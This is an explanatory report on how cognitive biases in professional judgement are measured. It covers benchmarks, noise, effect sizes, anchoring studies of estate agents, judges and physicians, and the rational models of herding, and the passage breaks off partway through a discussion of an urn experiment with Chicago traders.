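# Cognitive biases in professional judgement and how they are measured: anchoring, herding, loss aversion and overconfidence

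## What is a cognitive bias, and how can a study detect one?

A cognitive bias is a systematic departure of judgement or choice, in a predictable direction, from a stated standard, called the benchmark. The definition needs a benchmark because an estimate can only be too high relative to something. Psychologists began to catalogue these biases in the early 1970s, often with students as participants. Researchers have since looked for them in judges, doctors, investors, company executives and other people whose work is largely estimating and choosing.

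This report covers four biases. Anchoring shifts a person's estimate towards a number they considered beforehand. Herding means following other people's choices instead of one's own information. Loss aversion means giving a loss more weight than an equal gain. Overconfidence has several forms, including overprecision, which means being too sure that a belief is accurate.

### Three benchmarks

Researchers usually detect a bias by comparing judgements with the true value, with the laws of probability, or with answers to an equivalent question. A single experiment can involve more than one of these comparisons. *Judgment under Uncertainty* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1974) describes two groups of high school students who had five seconds to estimate a product. One group saw 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1, and its median estimate was 2,250. The other saw the same numbers in ascending order, and its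 median estimate was 512. Both estimates were far below the correct answer, 40,320. They were also inconsistent with each other, because the order of the numbers doesn't change their product.

An experimenter can run the consistency test without knowing the right answer. This makes it useful for studying professional judgement, where nobody can look up the correct sentence for a burglary or the correct damages for a broken leg.

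The standard example of judgement departing from the laws of probability is a problem about taxis, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* reproduces. In a city where 85% of cabs are Green and 15% are Blue, a witness to a night-time accident says the cab was Blue. Tests show that this witness names the colour correctly 80% of the time. Out of 100 such accidents, 15 would involve Blue cabs, and the witness would call 12 of them Blue. The other 85 would involve Green cabs, and the witness would wrongly call 17 of those Blue. So the cab is Blue in 12 of the 29 cases where the witness says it is, or about 41%. Kahneman and Tversky put versions of the problem to several hundred people, and the typical answer was 80%, which is the witness's accuracy with no allowance for how rare Blue cabs are.

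A person's judgements can be consistent but inaccurate, like those of an appraiser who values every house at exactly twice its price. When a person gives different answers to two equivalent questions, at least one answer must be wrong, but researchers cannot tell from the difference alone which answers are wrong or by how much.

### The dispute over benchmarks

Tversky and Kahneman's research became known as the heuristics and biases programme. They described three heuristics, or mental shortcuts: judging probability by resemblance to a stereotype, judging frequency by how easily examples come to mind, and estimating by adjusting from a starting number. They thought these shortcuts were generally useful but sometimes led to "severe and systematic errors". In their best-known demonstration, participants saw a wheel of fortune stop at a number, then estimated the percentage of African countries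 in the United Nations. The median estimate was 25 among people who had seen the wheel stop at 10, and 45 among those who had seen 65. Paying participants for accuracy did not shrink the gap. People with statistical training avoided elementary mistakes but made similar ones on subtler problems when they relied on intuition.

The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer, the programme's most persistent critic, argues in *The Bias Bias in Behavioral Economics* (2018) that researchers have a "bias bias", a tendency to see systematic error where there is only random error or no error at all. In his view, the benchmark is sometimes wrong for the task. Most people think that a fair coin is more likely to produce heads-heads-tails than heads-heads-heads. Psychologists long scored this as a mistake, because any three tosses are equally likely to give either string. But of the 16 possible sequences of four tosses,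 four contain heads-heads-tails and only three contain heads-heads-heads, so the popular intuition is correct when someone watches more than three tosses.

The same arithmetic supports the belief of basketball coaches and players that a shooter can get a "hot hand". In 1985 Gilovich and colleagues analysed 100 shots by each of 26 players, found no general rise in accuracy after three hits in a row, and called the hot hand an illusion. Yet in short random sequences a hit follows a streak of hits less often, on average, than one would expect. With four tosses of a fair coin, the average share of heads straight after two heads is about 42%, not 50%. The shortfall is smaller in longer sequences but does not vanish. A player whose accuracy holds steady after a streak is therefore doing better than chance would predict. Miller and Sanjurjo corrected for this shortfall in the original data and found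 that accuracy rose by 11 percentage points after a streak.

In other cases, both sides accept the benchmark but disagree about what a failure means. When 160 gynaecologists received the figures as conditional probabilities, only 21% could work out the chance that a woman with a positive mammogram has breast cancer. After they learned to convert the figures into counts of women, as in the taxi calculation above, 87% could. Gigerenzer concludes that the format caused the errors, and that a bias that a short course can correct is hardly a fixed flaw in thinking.

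Kahneman and Tversky defended their norms in a 1996 reply. Gigerenzer (2024) recalls in *The rationality wars* that they called the criticism "normative agnosticism". The dispute has never fully ended, but it affects some biases more than others. A wheel of fortune gives no information about Africa, so it is hard to think of an interpretation of that task that would make a 20-point gap reasonable. A prosecutor's demand, however, may give a judge information about the case. Disliking losses more than one enjoys gains breaks no law of probability, so anyone who calls loss aversion a bias must state another standard that it violates.

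### Bias and noise

Error has another source besides bias. Noise is unwanted scatter in judgements of the same case, with no consistent direction. Suppose the true value of something is 100 and five experts estimate it at 106, 108, 110, 112 and 114. Their average is 110, so the bias is 10. The estimates differ from their own average by −4, −2, 0, 2 and 4; the squares of these differences average 8, which is the variance, the usual measure of noise. The experts' errors against the truth are 6, 8, 10, 12 and 14, and the squares of those average 108. This last figure is the mean squared error, and it splits exactly:

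mean squared error = bias² + variance, or 108 = 10² + 8.

Average squared error splits into bias and variance because each expert's error is the group's shared error plus that expert's distance from the group average, and those distances sum to zero. If every miss counts the same regardless of its size, bias and variance no longer simply add up to the total error.

Averaging the five estimates removes the noise and leaves an error of 10. Members of a second panel estimate 90, 95, 100, 105 and 110. They disagree far more, but their bias is zero and their mean squared error is 50, less than half the first panel's, so agreement among experts is poor evidence of accuracy.

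Organisations can measure noise without knowing any true values. In a "noise audit", several employees who do the same job judge the same realistic case separately, and the auditor measures how much their judgements differ. In *A Conversation with Daniel Kahneman About ‘Noise’*, Kahneman told Nesterak about insurance underwriters whose judgements varied by about 55%, when their executives had expected about 10%. He suspected that noise is often a worse source of error than bias. Without the true values, however, an audit can't detect an error that all the judges share, so the first panel of experts would pass despite their common error of 10.

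Random error can also look like bias. In 1978 Lichtenstein and colleagues asked 39 students how many Americans die each year from each of 41 causes, and concluded that people overestimate rare causes and underestimate common ones. Gigerenzer points out that random error alone produces this pattern, because extreme true values tend to go with less extreme estimates. Extreme estimates also tend to go with less extreme true values, so when Hertwig and colleagues repeated the study and plotted the true values against the estimates, people seemed to underestimate the rare causes.

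### Four ways to look for a bias

In a vignette study, participants judge written cases whose details the researcher varies at random. Berthet (2022), in *The Impact of Cognitive Biases on Professionals’ Decision-Making*, describes one by Guthrie and colleagues with 167 US federal magistrate judges. Each judge read about an appeal and one of three rulings by the higher court, then said which of the three had been the most likely. Judges tended to pick the ruling they had read about. Because the rulings were assigned at random, they must have caused the difference in the judges' answers.

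Such a study cannot so easily identify the mental process behind the effect. Sánchez Ordóñez and colleagues found that a diagnosis suggested by the patient can sway a physician's own. Martínez and Martínez (2026), in *Distinguishing anchoring from confirmation bias in diagnostic vignette studies*, accept this result but question whether it shows anchoring. The suggestion might work as an anchor, or it might give the physician a hypothesis to seek support for, and Sánchez Ordóñez and colleagues had not recorded what the physicians suspected beforehand. A written case also does not reproduce the conditions on a ward. Martínez and Martínez note that time pressure and fatigue could make a bias worse there, while colleagues and physical examination could interrupt it.

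In an incentivised laboratory task, professionals work in a controlled setting and are paid according to how well they do. The experimenter builds the problem and so knows the right answer. A trader might see a ball drawn from one of two urns and bet on which urn it came from, with every probability fixed in advance. Payment meets the objection that participants had no reason to try. But the task is artificial, and a trader's experience of markets may be of little use in it. Tasks also differ in how much chance they give participants to learn. In a 1966 experiment that Gigerenzer recalls, Tversky and Edwards gave each participant 1,000 trials, whereas many later studies used text problems that take a few minutes. People judge differently when they experience probabilities than when they read about them, so results from a one-off task may not reflect the judgement of someone who gets regular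 feedback at work.

Field records show how professionals decided real cases, which can differ from how members of the same profession decide hypothetical ones. When Ebbesen and Konecni gave judges fictitious bail cases, the judges took account of relevant facts such as the defendant's criminal record. In real bail hearings, judges followed the prosecutor's recommendation almost exclusively. They may have deferred too much, but prosecutors may also have known things about the defendants that the files did not contain. Such alternative explanations are a standing weakness of field records, because nobody assigned the circumstances at random. Danziger and colleagues reported in 2011 that judges became less lenient as a session wore on and more lenient again after a food break. Other researchers soon disputed the finding. If weaker cases tend to come up late in a session, the order of cases could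 explain the pattern without hunger.

A questionnaire is the cheapest design, but its value depends on the questions. If executives forecast next year's stock market return and say how sure they are, researchers can later compare the answers with events. Opinions about bias can't be checked in the same way. Eldredge and Hill (2025), in *Cognitive biases as interrupters in evidence based practice decision-making*, asked 149 leaders of the US Medical Library Association which of 24 biases they had observed in decisions. The replies are evidence about what people notice in their colleagues, but they do not establish that the colleagues were biased.

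Most of these studies detect bias in a group, not in any one person. Each judge usually sees only one version of the case, so researchers can't know what that judge would have said about the other. If the two groups' averages differ by ten months, every judge may have moved by ten months, or half may have moved by twenty and the rest not at all. Guthrie and colleagues gave this warning about their own results. To measure bias in individuals, researchers need many decisions from each person. Trading records provide these, and in one analysis that Berthet cites, about 20% of investors showed either no sign of the bias being studied or its opposite. Whether such individual scores are stable enough to trust is a separate question.

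### Reading the size of an effect

Studies measure bias in different units, such as dollars, months and percentages, so researchers convert the results to a common scale to compare them. The effect size *d* is the difference between two group averages divided by the spread (the standard deviation) of individual answers. If one group averages 60, the other 50, and the spread is 20, then *d* = 10/20 = 0.5. The variant *g* includes a small correction for small samples. If the answers follow bell-shaped distributions, a *d* of 0.5 means that a randomly chosen member of the higher group gave a higher answer than a randomly chosen member of the lower group about 64% of the time. The same ten-point difference produces a larger *d* when individual answers within each group vary less.

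A confidence interval shows how precisely a study has estimated the difference. If researchers repeated a study many times and computed a 95% interval each time, about 95% of those intervals would contain the true difference. With 50 people in each group, the example above gives an interval of roughly 2 to 18 points, which is compatible with a trivial effect or a very large one. With 200 in each group, the interval narrows to 6 to 14 points.

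A meta-analysis pools many studies into one average, which can mislead when the true effect varies from study to study, a variation called heterogeneity. Suppose the mean effect is 0.5 and the true effects have a standard deviation of 0.3. Most settings will then have true effects between about −0.1 and 1.1, so the effect in a particular courtroom could be far from the mean. Findings in medical research on bias vary widely. Berthet cites three broad studies, taken from an earlier review, in which the reported frequency of anchoring ranged from 5.9% to 87.8%. *Cognitive Biases and Heuristics in Surgical Settings* (2025) screened 20,520 papers but could not carry out a meta-analysis because the studies it kept reported their results in such different ways.

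Publication bias is the tendency for striking results to be published and null results to go unpublished. It inflates average effects, especially in small studies. With 20 people per group, a difference has to reach a *d* of about 0.64 to be statistically significant. If journals accept only significant results, every published study of this size will show an effect at least that large, even if the true effect is 0.2. Research on nudges, which are changes in how a choice is presented that are meant to steer people, suggests how large the inflation can be. A meta-analysis of 212 studies found a small-to-medium effect, but Gigerenzer reports that when other researchers corrected for publication bias, they found no benefit in any domain.

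### What the research on four professions consists of

Berthet reviewed 79 articles on management, finance, medicine and law. Overconfidence was the most common bias across the four fields, while herding rarely appeared outside finance. In management, most of the quantitative evidence was about overconfidence among chief executives and the framing effect, in which people choose differently when the same options are presented as gains or as losses. In finance, it was mostly about overconfidence and the disposition effect, the tendency to sell winning shares too early and keep losing ones too long, which researchers usually trace to loss aversion. Studies of judges dealt mostly with anchoring, hindsight bias (seeing an event as more predictable once it has happened) and confirmation bias (favouring evidence for what one already believes). In medicine, the best-supported biases were preferring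 harm through inaction to harm through action, favouring treatments whose benefits are presented as relative risks, and relying on whatever comes easily to mind.

"Most recurrent" describes what researchers chose to study, not how strong the biases are. For this narrative review, Berthet searched for articles using the phrase "cognitive biases" together with "decision making", which favours work by researchers who were looking for a bias.

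The professions also differ in the kind of evidence available. Behavioural finance began in the 1980s as an attempt to explain market prices that standard theory could not, and brokers record every trade, so its researchers work mainly with secondary data, which others collected for another purpose. In medicine and law, researchers cannot ethically mislead real patients or defendants to see what happens. Reviewing known errors is no substitute, because knowing the outcome affects how many biases people see. When Zwaan and colleagues asked 37 physicians to spot biases in written cases, they found an average of 3.45 per case if the outcome implied a wrong diagnosis and 1.75 if it implied a correct one. Researchers therefore rely mainly on vignettes, which were used in 77% of the 213 medical studies in a 2015 review by Blumenthal-Barby and Krieger. Nursing is similar. *Cognitive biases in nursing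 students' clinical decision-making* (2026) cites a review in which only 16 of 77 studies used real-world observation or patients' charts.

Berthet rates the financial evidence above the vignettes because it comes from real choices. It is more realistic, but a vignette is better at isolating a cause, and most of the financial studies concern private investors, who are not professionals. The medical literature has the same problem, since only 34% of the studies that Blumenthal-Barby and Krieger counted had tested medical personnel. The evidence is thinnest in management, where much of the writing on strategic decisions consists of anecdotes about famous corporate blunders, explained afterwards by whichever bias seems to fit. In one of the few experiments, Hodgkinson and colleagues found a strong framing effect among management students, which disappeared when the students first drew a diagram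 of the causes at work in the problem. Senior managers at a bank showed the same pattern.

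## How far does an arbitrary number shift a professional's estimate?

In the standard anchoring experiment, the researcher randomly assigns each participant a high or low number, called the anchor. The researcher asks whether a quantity is higher or lower than the anchor, and then asks for an exact estimate. Tversky and Kahneman established this design with an experiment that used a wheel of fortune to set the anchor for a question about African countries in the United Nations.

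Researchers often express the gap between the two groups' estimates as an anchoring index. Li, Maniadis and Sedikides (2021), in *Anchoring in Economics*, give the formula:

anchoring index = (median estimate after high anchor − median estimate after low anchor) / (high anchor − low anchor).

Suppose one group of valuers considers whether a house is worth more or less than $300,000, and another group considers the same question with $400,000. Their median valuations are $330,000 and $370,000. The anchors are $100,000 apart and the valuations are $40,000 apart, so the index is 40%. An index of zero means that the anchor made no difference, and 100% means that the estimates differ by as much as the anchors. For the wheel of fortune, the index is 20/55, or 36%.

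The index depends on which anchors the researcher picks. Quattrone and colleagues asked people whether the average college textbook cost more or less than $7,128.53. Plous (1993) reports in *Anchoring and Adjustment* that absurd anchors like this one worked as well as plausible ones, and that the team concluded the effect grows with the anchor's distance and then levels off. A $50 shift in the estimated price of a textbook would be large, but if the anchors were $7,000 apart, the index would be under 1%.

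Comparing a high-anchor group with a low-anchor group also doesn't show which anchor shifted the estimates. That requires a third group that sees no anchor. Plous included one when he surveyed more than 2,000 people between 1985 and 1987 about the chance of nuclear war. People who first considered whether the chance was above or below 1% gave lower estimates than the group without an anchor, and those who considered 90% or 99% gave higher ones. All these comparisons are between groups, and Röseler, Weber and colleagues, in *Measurements of Susceptibility to Anchoring are Unreliable*, warn against scoring individuals the same way.

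### Estate agents

In 1987 Northcraft and Neale took dozens of estate agents to one of two houses for sale in Tucson, Arizona. Appraisers had valued one at $74,900 and the other at $135,000. Each agent had twenty minutes to look around and received a ten-page packet with details of the house, recent sales nearby and other homes on the market. The packets for a given house were identical except for the listing price, which was about 4% or 12% above or below the appraised value.

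Plous reproduces the agents' average answers for the more expensive house. Those who saw a listing price of $119,900 appraised it at $114,204, and those who saw $149,900 appraised it at $128,754. A $30,000 difference in listing price moved the average appraisal by $14,550, which gives an index of 49% (calculated from means, since Plous doesn't give medians). The agents also named a suitable selling price, a reasonable price to pay and the lowest offer they would accept as the seller. The indices for those answers range from 42% to 53%.

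Most of the shift in appraisals came from the lowest listing price. Agents who saw $129,900, $139,900 or $149,900 gave average appraisals within $3,800 of one another, and the index between $129,900 and $149,900 is only 10%. Too few agents saw each price to establish the shape of the relationship, but these averages are a reason not to treat 49% as a constant.

It is also debatable whether the agents made a mistake. A listing price is usually somebody's considered opinion of what a house will sell for, and the agents had no way of knowing that the researchers had made this one up, so giving it some weight would be sensible. Yet only about one agent in ten named the listing price among their top three considerations, which looks less sensible. Some may have been reluctant to admit using it, but Plous thinks many were unaware of its influence. A later field experiment, *Real estate list price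 anchoring and cognitive ability*, produced an even larger index for estate agents, 67%.

### Prosecutors' demands and loaded dice

Research on criminal sentencing has tested a number that is closer to arbitrary. In German courts the prosecutor demands a specific sentence, which judges have good reason to consider, so Englich and Mussweiler used a less credible source. They gave trial judges with an average of more than 15 years' experience the file of a rape case in which the demand came from a first-year computer science student in the role of prosecutor. As Mussweiler, Englich and Strack report in *Anchoring effect*, judges who considered a demand of 34 months gave sentences almost 8 months longer than judges who considered a demand of 12 months. The index is a little over a third, close to the figure for the wheel of fortune.

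Englich, Mussweiler and Strack (2006), in *Playing dice with criminal sentences*, then tested whether a number with no authority would still shift sentences. In one experiment, a journalist asked whether the sentence in the rape case would be higher or lower than a given number of years, either one or three. Sentences moved towards the number in the question.

*Blind or Biased?* (Englich, 2006) describes an experiment with judges and prosecutors who had 13 years' experience on average and were recruited at a training conference. They read about a woman who had stolen from a supermarket for the twelfth time, along with the relevant passages of the penal code. They then saw a prosecutor's demand of either three or nine months on probation, and were told clearly that the number was random and reflected no legal expertise. They said whether the demand was too low, too high or just right, and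 then passed sentence. Those who had seen nine months gave higher sentences than those who had seen three.

In the last of the three sentencing experiments, the participants, junior lawyers with some first experience of criminal cases, threw a pair of dice so that they would believe the number was random. They wrote the total into the questionnaire as the prosecutor's demand. The researchers had loaded the dice to give three or nine. Afterwards 79% of the participants called the number irrelevant to their decision, yet those who threw nine gave longer sentences. The averages were about 8 months for a nine and 5 months for a three, according to interest.co.nz, a news site that wrongly describes the participants as judges. These rounded figures give an index of about 50%, though the exact value could be anywhere from a third to two thirds.

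The clearest test of an arbitrary number used the least experienced lawyers, while experienced lawyers had to take the researchers' word that their number was random. Englich and colleagues found no sign in any of these studies that experience reduced the effect. The only difference was that experienced judges were more certain of their sentences than junior lawyers were.

These cases were hypothetical, and participants had to compare the number with a fitting sentence before deciding, which judges aren't asked to do in court. Rachlinski, Wistrich and Guthrie (2015), in *Can Judges Make Reliable Numeric Judgments?*, tested more ordinary influences on over 600 trial judges in three countries, again with hypothetical cases. Judges awarded more compensation when they learned of a legal cap on damages. They were also influenced by a plaintiff's mention of an award on a television court show,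 and they imposed shorter sentences when they had to answer in months instead of years. Court files from real trials also show longer sentences when prosecutors demand more. But prosecutors demand more when the crime is worse, so we can't tell from the files whether the demand anchors judges or they simply agree with the prosecutor about the facts.

### A note in the emergency department

Ly, Shekelle and Song (2023), in *Evidence for Anchoring Bias During Physician Decision-Making*, faced the same difficulty with medical records and partly got round it. They examined 108,019 visits between 2011 and 2018 to emergency departments run by the US Department of Veterans Affairs, all by patients with congestive heart failure who were short of breath. The cause could have been worsening heart failure or a pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lung, which requires different tests.

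Before the physician sees the patient, a triage nurse records the reason for the visit. This note mentioned heart failure in 4.1% of visits. After adjusting for differences between patients and comparing visits to the same physician, Ly and colleagues found that physicians tested for embolism in 8.8% of visits with such a note and 13.4% of the others, a reduction of about a third. When physicians did test for embolism, they took 15.5 minutes longer to do so if the note mentioned heart failure. They were also more likely to order a blood test for worsening heart failure in visits with such a note.

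The note was true and, unlike a dice throw, not random. Patients who had it had usually had heart failure for longer, had been admitted to hospital with it more often, and showed fewer warning signs of a clot. A physician could reasonably have taken the note as a hint that embolism was less likely. Ly and colleagues checked whether embolism was rarer in these patients. Within 30 days, 1.2% of patients with the note and 1.1% of the others had received a diagnosis of embolism, after adjustment. In the emergency department, the figures had been 0.08% and 0.23%. It appears that clots were about equally common in the two groups but that physicians found them later when the note mentioned heart failure.

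About 4,400 visits had such a note, so the 30-day comparison rests on roughly 45 embolisms in that group. The confidence interval for the difference runs from 0.23 percentage points lower to 0.36 higher. Even at the lower end, the risk would have been only about a fifth smaller, whereas physicians tested a third less. That favours the bias interpretation but doesn't settle it. Physicians decide whom to test by each patient's risk, and two groups with the same average risk can contain different numbers of patients who seem worth testing. The records also omitted some of what a physician would have seen, such as swollen legs or coughing up blood. Patients who told the nurse that their heart failure was back probably told the physician too, so their words may have mattered more than the note.

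This case involved no number, so it has no index to compare with the judges' or the estate agents'. Physicians use "anchoring" to mean settling on an early piece of information and failing to move far enough from it. The note could have worked by suggesting a diagnosis to confirm, and Martínez and Martínez found the same ambiguity in diagnostic vignettes. Ly and colleagues think that anchoring probably contributes little to delayed diagnosis compared with other causes.

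### The size of the effect across studies

The largest meta-analysis, *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, combines 2,601 effect sizes, most of them from outside the professions. Across the 1,280 that compare a high anchor with a low one, the average *g* is 0.825 (95% confidence interval 0.765 to 0.884). If estimates are normally distributed, someone who saw the high anchor would give a higher estimate than someone who saw the low one about 72% of the time. The researchers found extensive publication bias, but the effect remained large after they corrected for it.

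Almost 94% of the variation in results reflects real differences between studies rather than sampling error, so study design matters a great deal. Anchoring was weaker, or absent, when the anchor was a random number, when it referred to a different quantity from the estimate, and when people came across it without having to consider it. It was also weaker when studies paid participants for accuracy or helped them resist the bias.

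These comparisons are between studies that differ in many ways at once. A study that pays its participants may also use different questions and anchors. *A Metastudy on Anchoring Effect Moderators* addresses this by varying the conditions experimentally among 1,968 participants, following a plan registered in advance. Anchors that gave less useful information about the answer had less effect, as in the meta-analysis. Payment made little or no difference, as Tversky and Kahneman had found with their wheel of fortune, so the weaker anchoring in studies that paid participants probably has another cause.

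If people move further towards informative numbers than towards random ones, part of the average effect is a reasonable use of information, and an average across all anchors overstates the effect of an arbitrary number. The dice experiment's index of perhaps a half would then look unusually high for a number that everyone could see was random.

Two narrower meta-analyses fit this reading. In *Anchoring Effect in Legal Decision-Making*, Bystranowski, Janik and colleagues (2021) combined 93 effect sizes from 29 studies with 8,549 participants, many of them lay people playing jurors. The average *d* was 0.58 in studies with a control group and 0.91 in those without one. Some gap is to be expected, because comparison with a control group measures the effect of one anchor, whereas comparing a high anchor with a low one adds the effects of two. The legal effect is about as large as the general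 one, although Bystranowski and colleagues found signs of possible publication bias.

Across 53 studies of the prices at which people say they would buy or sell something, Li and colleagues found a moderate anchoring effect, smaller than the early experiments had suggested. In the usual design, a participant says whether they would buy an item for a given sum and then states the most they would pay. Random anchors, such as the last two digits of a participant's social security number, had weaker effects than anchors with some apparent relevance, and payment again made no clear difference. Anchors also shifted selling prices less than buying prices, possibly because sellers think about what the market will pay, while buyers have only their own sense of what an item is worth. A juror considering a claim for damages is in a similar position to the buyer, since pain has no market price, and the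 claim at least looks relevant.

The meta-analyses disagree about expertise. *50 Years of Anchoring*, an earlier version of the largest one, lists knowledge among the factors that weaken anchoring, and in the metastudy people who felt they knew more about a question shifted their estimates less. But Townson (2019), in *The Anchoring Effect*, pooled 84 effect sizes and found that relevant expertise was associated with stronger anchoring, both overall and in legal studies. An older meta-analysis of negotiations by Orr and Guthrie found a smaller effect among professionals, but the difference was not statistically significant. Bystranowski and colleagues describe their own evidence on legal expertise as preliminary.

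Part of the conflict may come from treating different things as expertise. Someone who knows roughly how long the Volga is has little need of an anchor. A judge knows the penal code, but the code permits a range of sentences, and experience may not narrow that range. Studies of professionals also tend to use professional materials, where the anchor is a demand or a listing price, and in Townson's data, too, anchors that carry meaning have stronger effects. Someone comparing studies could easily mistake the effect of a more meaningful anchor for an effect of expertise.

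### Why anchors work

Tversky and Kahneman explained anchoring as insufficient adjustment. In their account, people start from the anchor, see that it is wrong, and move away until they reach a value that seems plausible. Because they stop at the edge of the plausible range nearest the anchor, their estimates end up too close to it. The theory does not easily explain why anchors that are already plausible have an effect, since people have no reason to move away from them.

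It also implies that people who must hurry will stop sooner and stay closer to the anchor. Röseler, Incerti and colleagues (2025), in *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model*, tested this in four preregistered studies with 898 participants. In one, 180 people estimated the lengths of rivers after hints that were double or half the true figure. Some had two minutes and others had no time limit. Estimates were 1,567 km longer on average after high hints than after low ones, but the time limit did not significantly widen the gap. The other three studies found no effect of time either. Two of them are weaker evidence, because their unusual answer formats largely removed the anchoring that time pressure was supposed to strengthen. In the river study, moreover, people with a time limit finished in half the time but did not report feeling more hurried.

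Other evidence is more favourable to the theory. When Frech and colleagues asked people in a price negotiation to report every step of their thinking, the participants described moving in one direction by smaller and smaller amounts. The metastudy found stronger anchoring among people partly distracted by another task, as one would expect if adjusting takes effort. But FORRT's *The Anchoring-and-Adjustment Heuristic*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists one failed and one mixed attempt to repeat the classic experiments on adjustment. In the mixed one, anchoring was robust, but neither a warning nor a second task changed its strength. Röseler and colleagues would discard the current version of the theory but still expect some form of adjustment to prove right.

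Selective accessibility explains anchoring through memory. A person deciding whether a textbook costs more than some high figure thinks of expensive textbooks, and these examples are still in mind when the person estimates the average price. In the fourth experiment of *Playing dice with criminal sentences*, incriminating arguments came to mind more readily after a high demand than after a low one, as the theory predicts. However, Röseler and colleagues regard the theory as falsified, citing later work by Harris and colleagues (2019) and Bahník (2021), and the pattern of results in the metastudy fits adjustment better. The theory also does not easily explain why people are influenced by starting points they know to be wrong. Many people asked for the freezing point of vodka begin from that of water, though they have no need to look for evidence that the two are the same.

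In 2012 Frederick and Mochon proposed scale distortion, in which an anchor changes how people turn their beliefs into numbers without changing the beliefs. Rachlinski and colleagues describe the experiments, in which people who had just estimated the weight of a raccoon gave lower estimates for the weight of a giraffe, as though 1,700 pounds now sounded enormous. They were still thinking of a giraffe of the same size, since their estimates of its height, how many lions its carcass would feed and how many grand pianos would balance it didn't change.

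Evidence from mock trials is mixed on scale distortion. Bystranowski and colleagues cite an experiment by Chapman and Bornstein in which larger claims brought larger awards but didn't change how badly people thought the plaintiff had suffered, as the theory predicts. But Englich cites the same experiment as showing that larger claims also raised people's estimates of the probability that the defendant had caused the injury, which a distorted sense of dollars should not affect. The incriminating arguments in the sentencing experiment are also hard for the theory to explain if they reflect a changed view of the case. Bystranowski and colleagues conclude that the evidence doesn't favour either selective accessibility or scale distortion, and suggest that each may explain some kinds of anchoring.

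Which explanation is right matters for courts. If anchors distort only the scale, judges could still rank offences by seriousness without being affected, and the anchor would distort only how they convert that ranking into a sentence in months. If anchors change what judges remember about a case, the ranking could be distorted too.

Numeric priming is the simpler idea that any number fresh in the mind will pull an estimate towards it. The most striking support came from subliminal anchoring, in which researchers flash a number on a screen too briefly for people to notice it. Mussweiler and Englich reported in 2005 that such numbers shifted estimates of Germany's average annual temperature. A year later Reitsma-van Rooijen and Daamen reported a similar effect on people who had to answer quickly. In 2021 Röseler and colleagues repeated both experiments with large samples and plans registered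 in advance. According to FORRT's *Subliminal anchoring*, they found no sign of the first effect, and the pattern in the second experiment was, if anything, the reverse of the one predicted.

Evidence is also weak that people's estimates shift when they merely see a number unrelated to the question. In 2008 Critcher and Gilovich reported that the number on a football player's shirt affected predictions of how well he would play. Replication Index's *Incidental Anchoring Bites the Dust* rejects the claim that such incidental numbers act as anchors, and Shanks and colleagues reached the same conclusion in 2020 from a meta-analysis and new experiments. The lawyers who threw dice had to consider the result as a possible sentence, and there is little reason to think that merely seeing the same number on a passing bus would have affected their judgement.

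## When do professionals follow others against their own information?

Herding is harder to call a bias than anchoring, because other people's choices usually hold information. A lawyer whose judgement in a shoplifting case moves towards the number rolled on a die is making a mistake, since the roll has nothing to do with the case. Someone who copies other people may be using the best evidence available. When a trader follows the crowd, researchers therefore have to work out whether a sensible person with the same information would have done so too.

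### How copying can be rational

The standard model of rational copying dates from 1992. *Information Cascades* (Alevy, Haigh and List, 2006) illustrates it with two urns. Urn A contains two balls marked *a* and one marked *b*, and urn B contains one marked *a* and two marked *b*. An experimenter picks one urn at random without revealing which. People then take turns to draw a ball in private, put it back, and announce which urn they think it came from. The letter on the ball matches the urn two times in three. Each person hears the earlier announcements but never sees the earlier balls.

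Suppose the first two people each draw an *a* and announce A. The third person can infer what they drew, but then draws a *b*. The chance of this sequence depends on the urn:

- from Urn A: 2/3 × 2/3 × 1/3 = 4/27
- from Urn B: 1/3 × 1/3 × 2/3 = 2/27

Both urns were equally likely at the start, so Bayes' rule gives A a probability of 4/(4 + 2), or two thirds. In effect, the *b* cancels one of the two *a*s. The third person should therefore announce A, but would have done so with either ball, so the fourth person learns nothing from the announcement. The fourth person and everyone after that face the same choice and should also announce A, which creates an information cascade.

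The calculation assumes that the second person, on hearing A and drawing a *b*, would have announced B. The evidence at that point is evenly balanced, so tossing a coin would be just as reasonable, and Bikhchandani and Sharma (2001) assume a coin toss in *Herd Behavior in Financial Markets*. The second announcement is then weaker evidence, and the third person's probability for A falls to five ninths, which is still enough to start a cascade.

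Some cascades settle on the wrong urn. If people go with their own ball when the evidence is balanced, the first two draws both point to the right urn with probability 4/9 and to the wrong one with probability 1/9. Otherwise the draws cancel out and the next two people start afresh, so one cascade in five is wrong. A person acting alone would be wrong one time in three, so copying helps the individual, but a hundred people who could see all the balls would almost never be wrong. The benefit of copying nearly disappears when the information is weaker. Bikhchandani and Sharma calculate that if each signal is right only 55% of the time, 43.4% of cascades are wrong, compared with 45% of people acting alone.

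The group does badly because it stops learning once the cascade begins. If the second to tenth people in a queue of a hundred followed their own signals, the other ninety would have far better evidence, though some of those early people would make worse choices themselves. A small piece of public news can end a cascade, because the people in it know that it may rest on only two draws.

By the benchmark of Bayes' rule, the third person makes an error by trusting the *b* instead of following the others, even when following them leads to the wrong urn.

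### Other reasons for acting alike

Professionals may also copy others to protect their reputations. Bikhchandani and Sharma describe a model by Scharfstein and Stein in which two investment managers consider the same opportunity, one after the other. Neither the managers nor their employers know whether the managers are good. Good managers all see the same informative signal, which is sometimes misleading, while bad managers see only noise. Two good managers therefore agree even when they are wrong, whereas two bad ones agree only by chance. If the second manager copies the first and the investment fails, the employer may conclude that two able people were unlucky, whereas a manager who fails alone looks incompetent. The second manager therefore copies the first, whatever their own signal was.

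Pay can have a similar effect. A manager whose bonus depends on keeping up with a benchmark portfolio has a reason to hold something close to that portfolio. Some people may also prefer to conform, even when they learn nothing from others and nobody rewards them. A manager who copies others for the sake of reputation or a bonus may be acting rationally but serving clients badly, so whether the copying counts as an error depends on whether it is judged by the manager's interests or the clients'.

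People can also act alike without copying anyone. If interest rates rise suddenly, many investors will sell shares because shares have become less attractive. Bikhchandani and Sharma call this "spurious herding", since each investor would have sold without seeing what the others did.

### Chicago traders and the urns

Alevy and colleagues ran the urn task with 55 professionals from the floor of the Chicago Board of Trade, a futures exchange, and 54 undergraduates at the University of Maryland. The professionals were independent traders, brokers, clerks and an exchange employee, according to an earlier version of the paper. Groups of five or six played 15 rounds, taking turns in a random order. In most sessions a correct answer earned a professional $4 and a student $1.

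Some groups used the urns described above. Others used urns with four extra *a* balls in each, so that Urn A held six *a* and one *b*, and Urn B held five *a* and two *b*. With these urns, drawing an *a* is weak evidence for Urn A, while drawing a *b* is stronger evidence for Urn B. After two *a* balls and one *b*, Urn B is more likely, but a player who only counted balls would choose Urn A.

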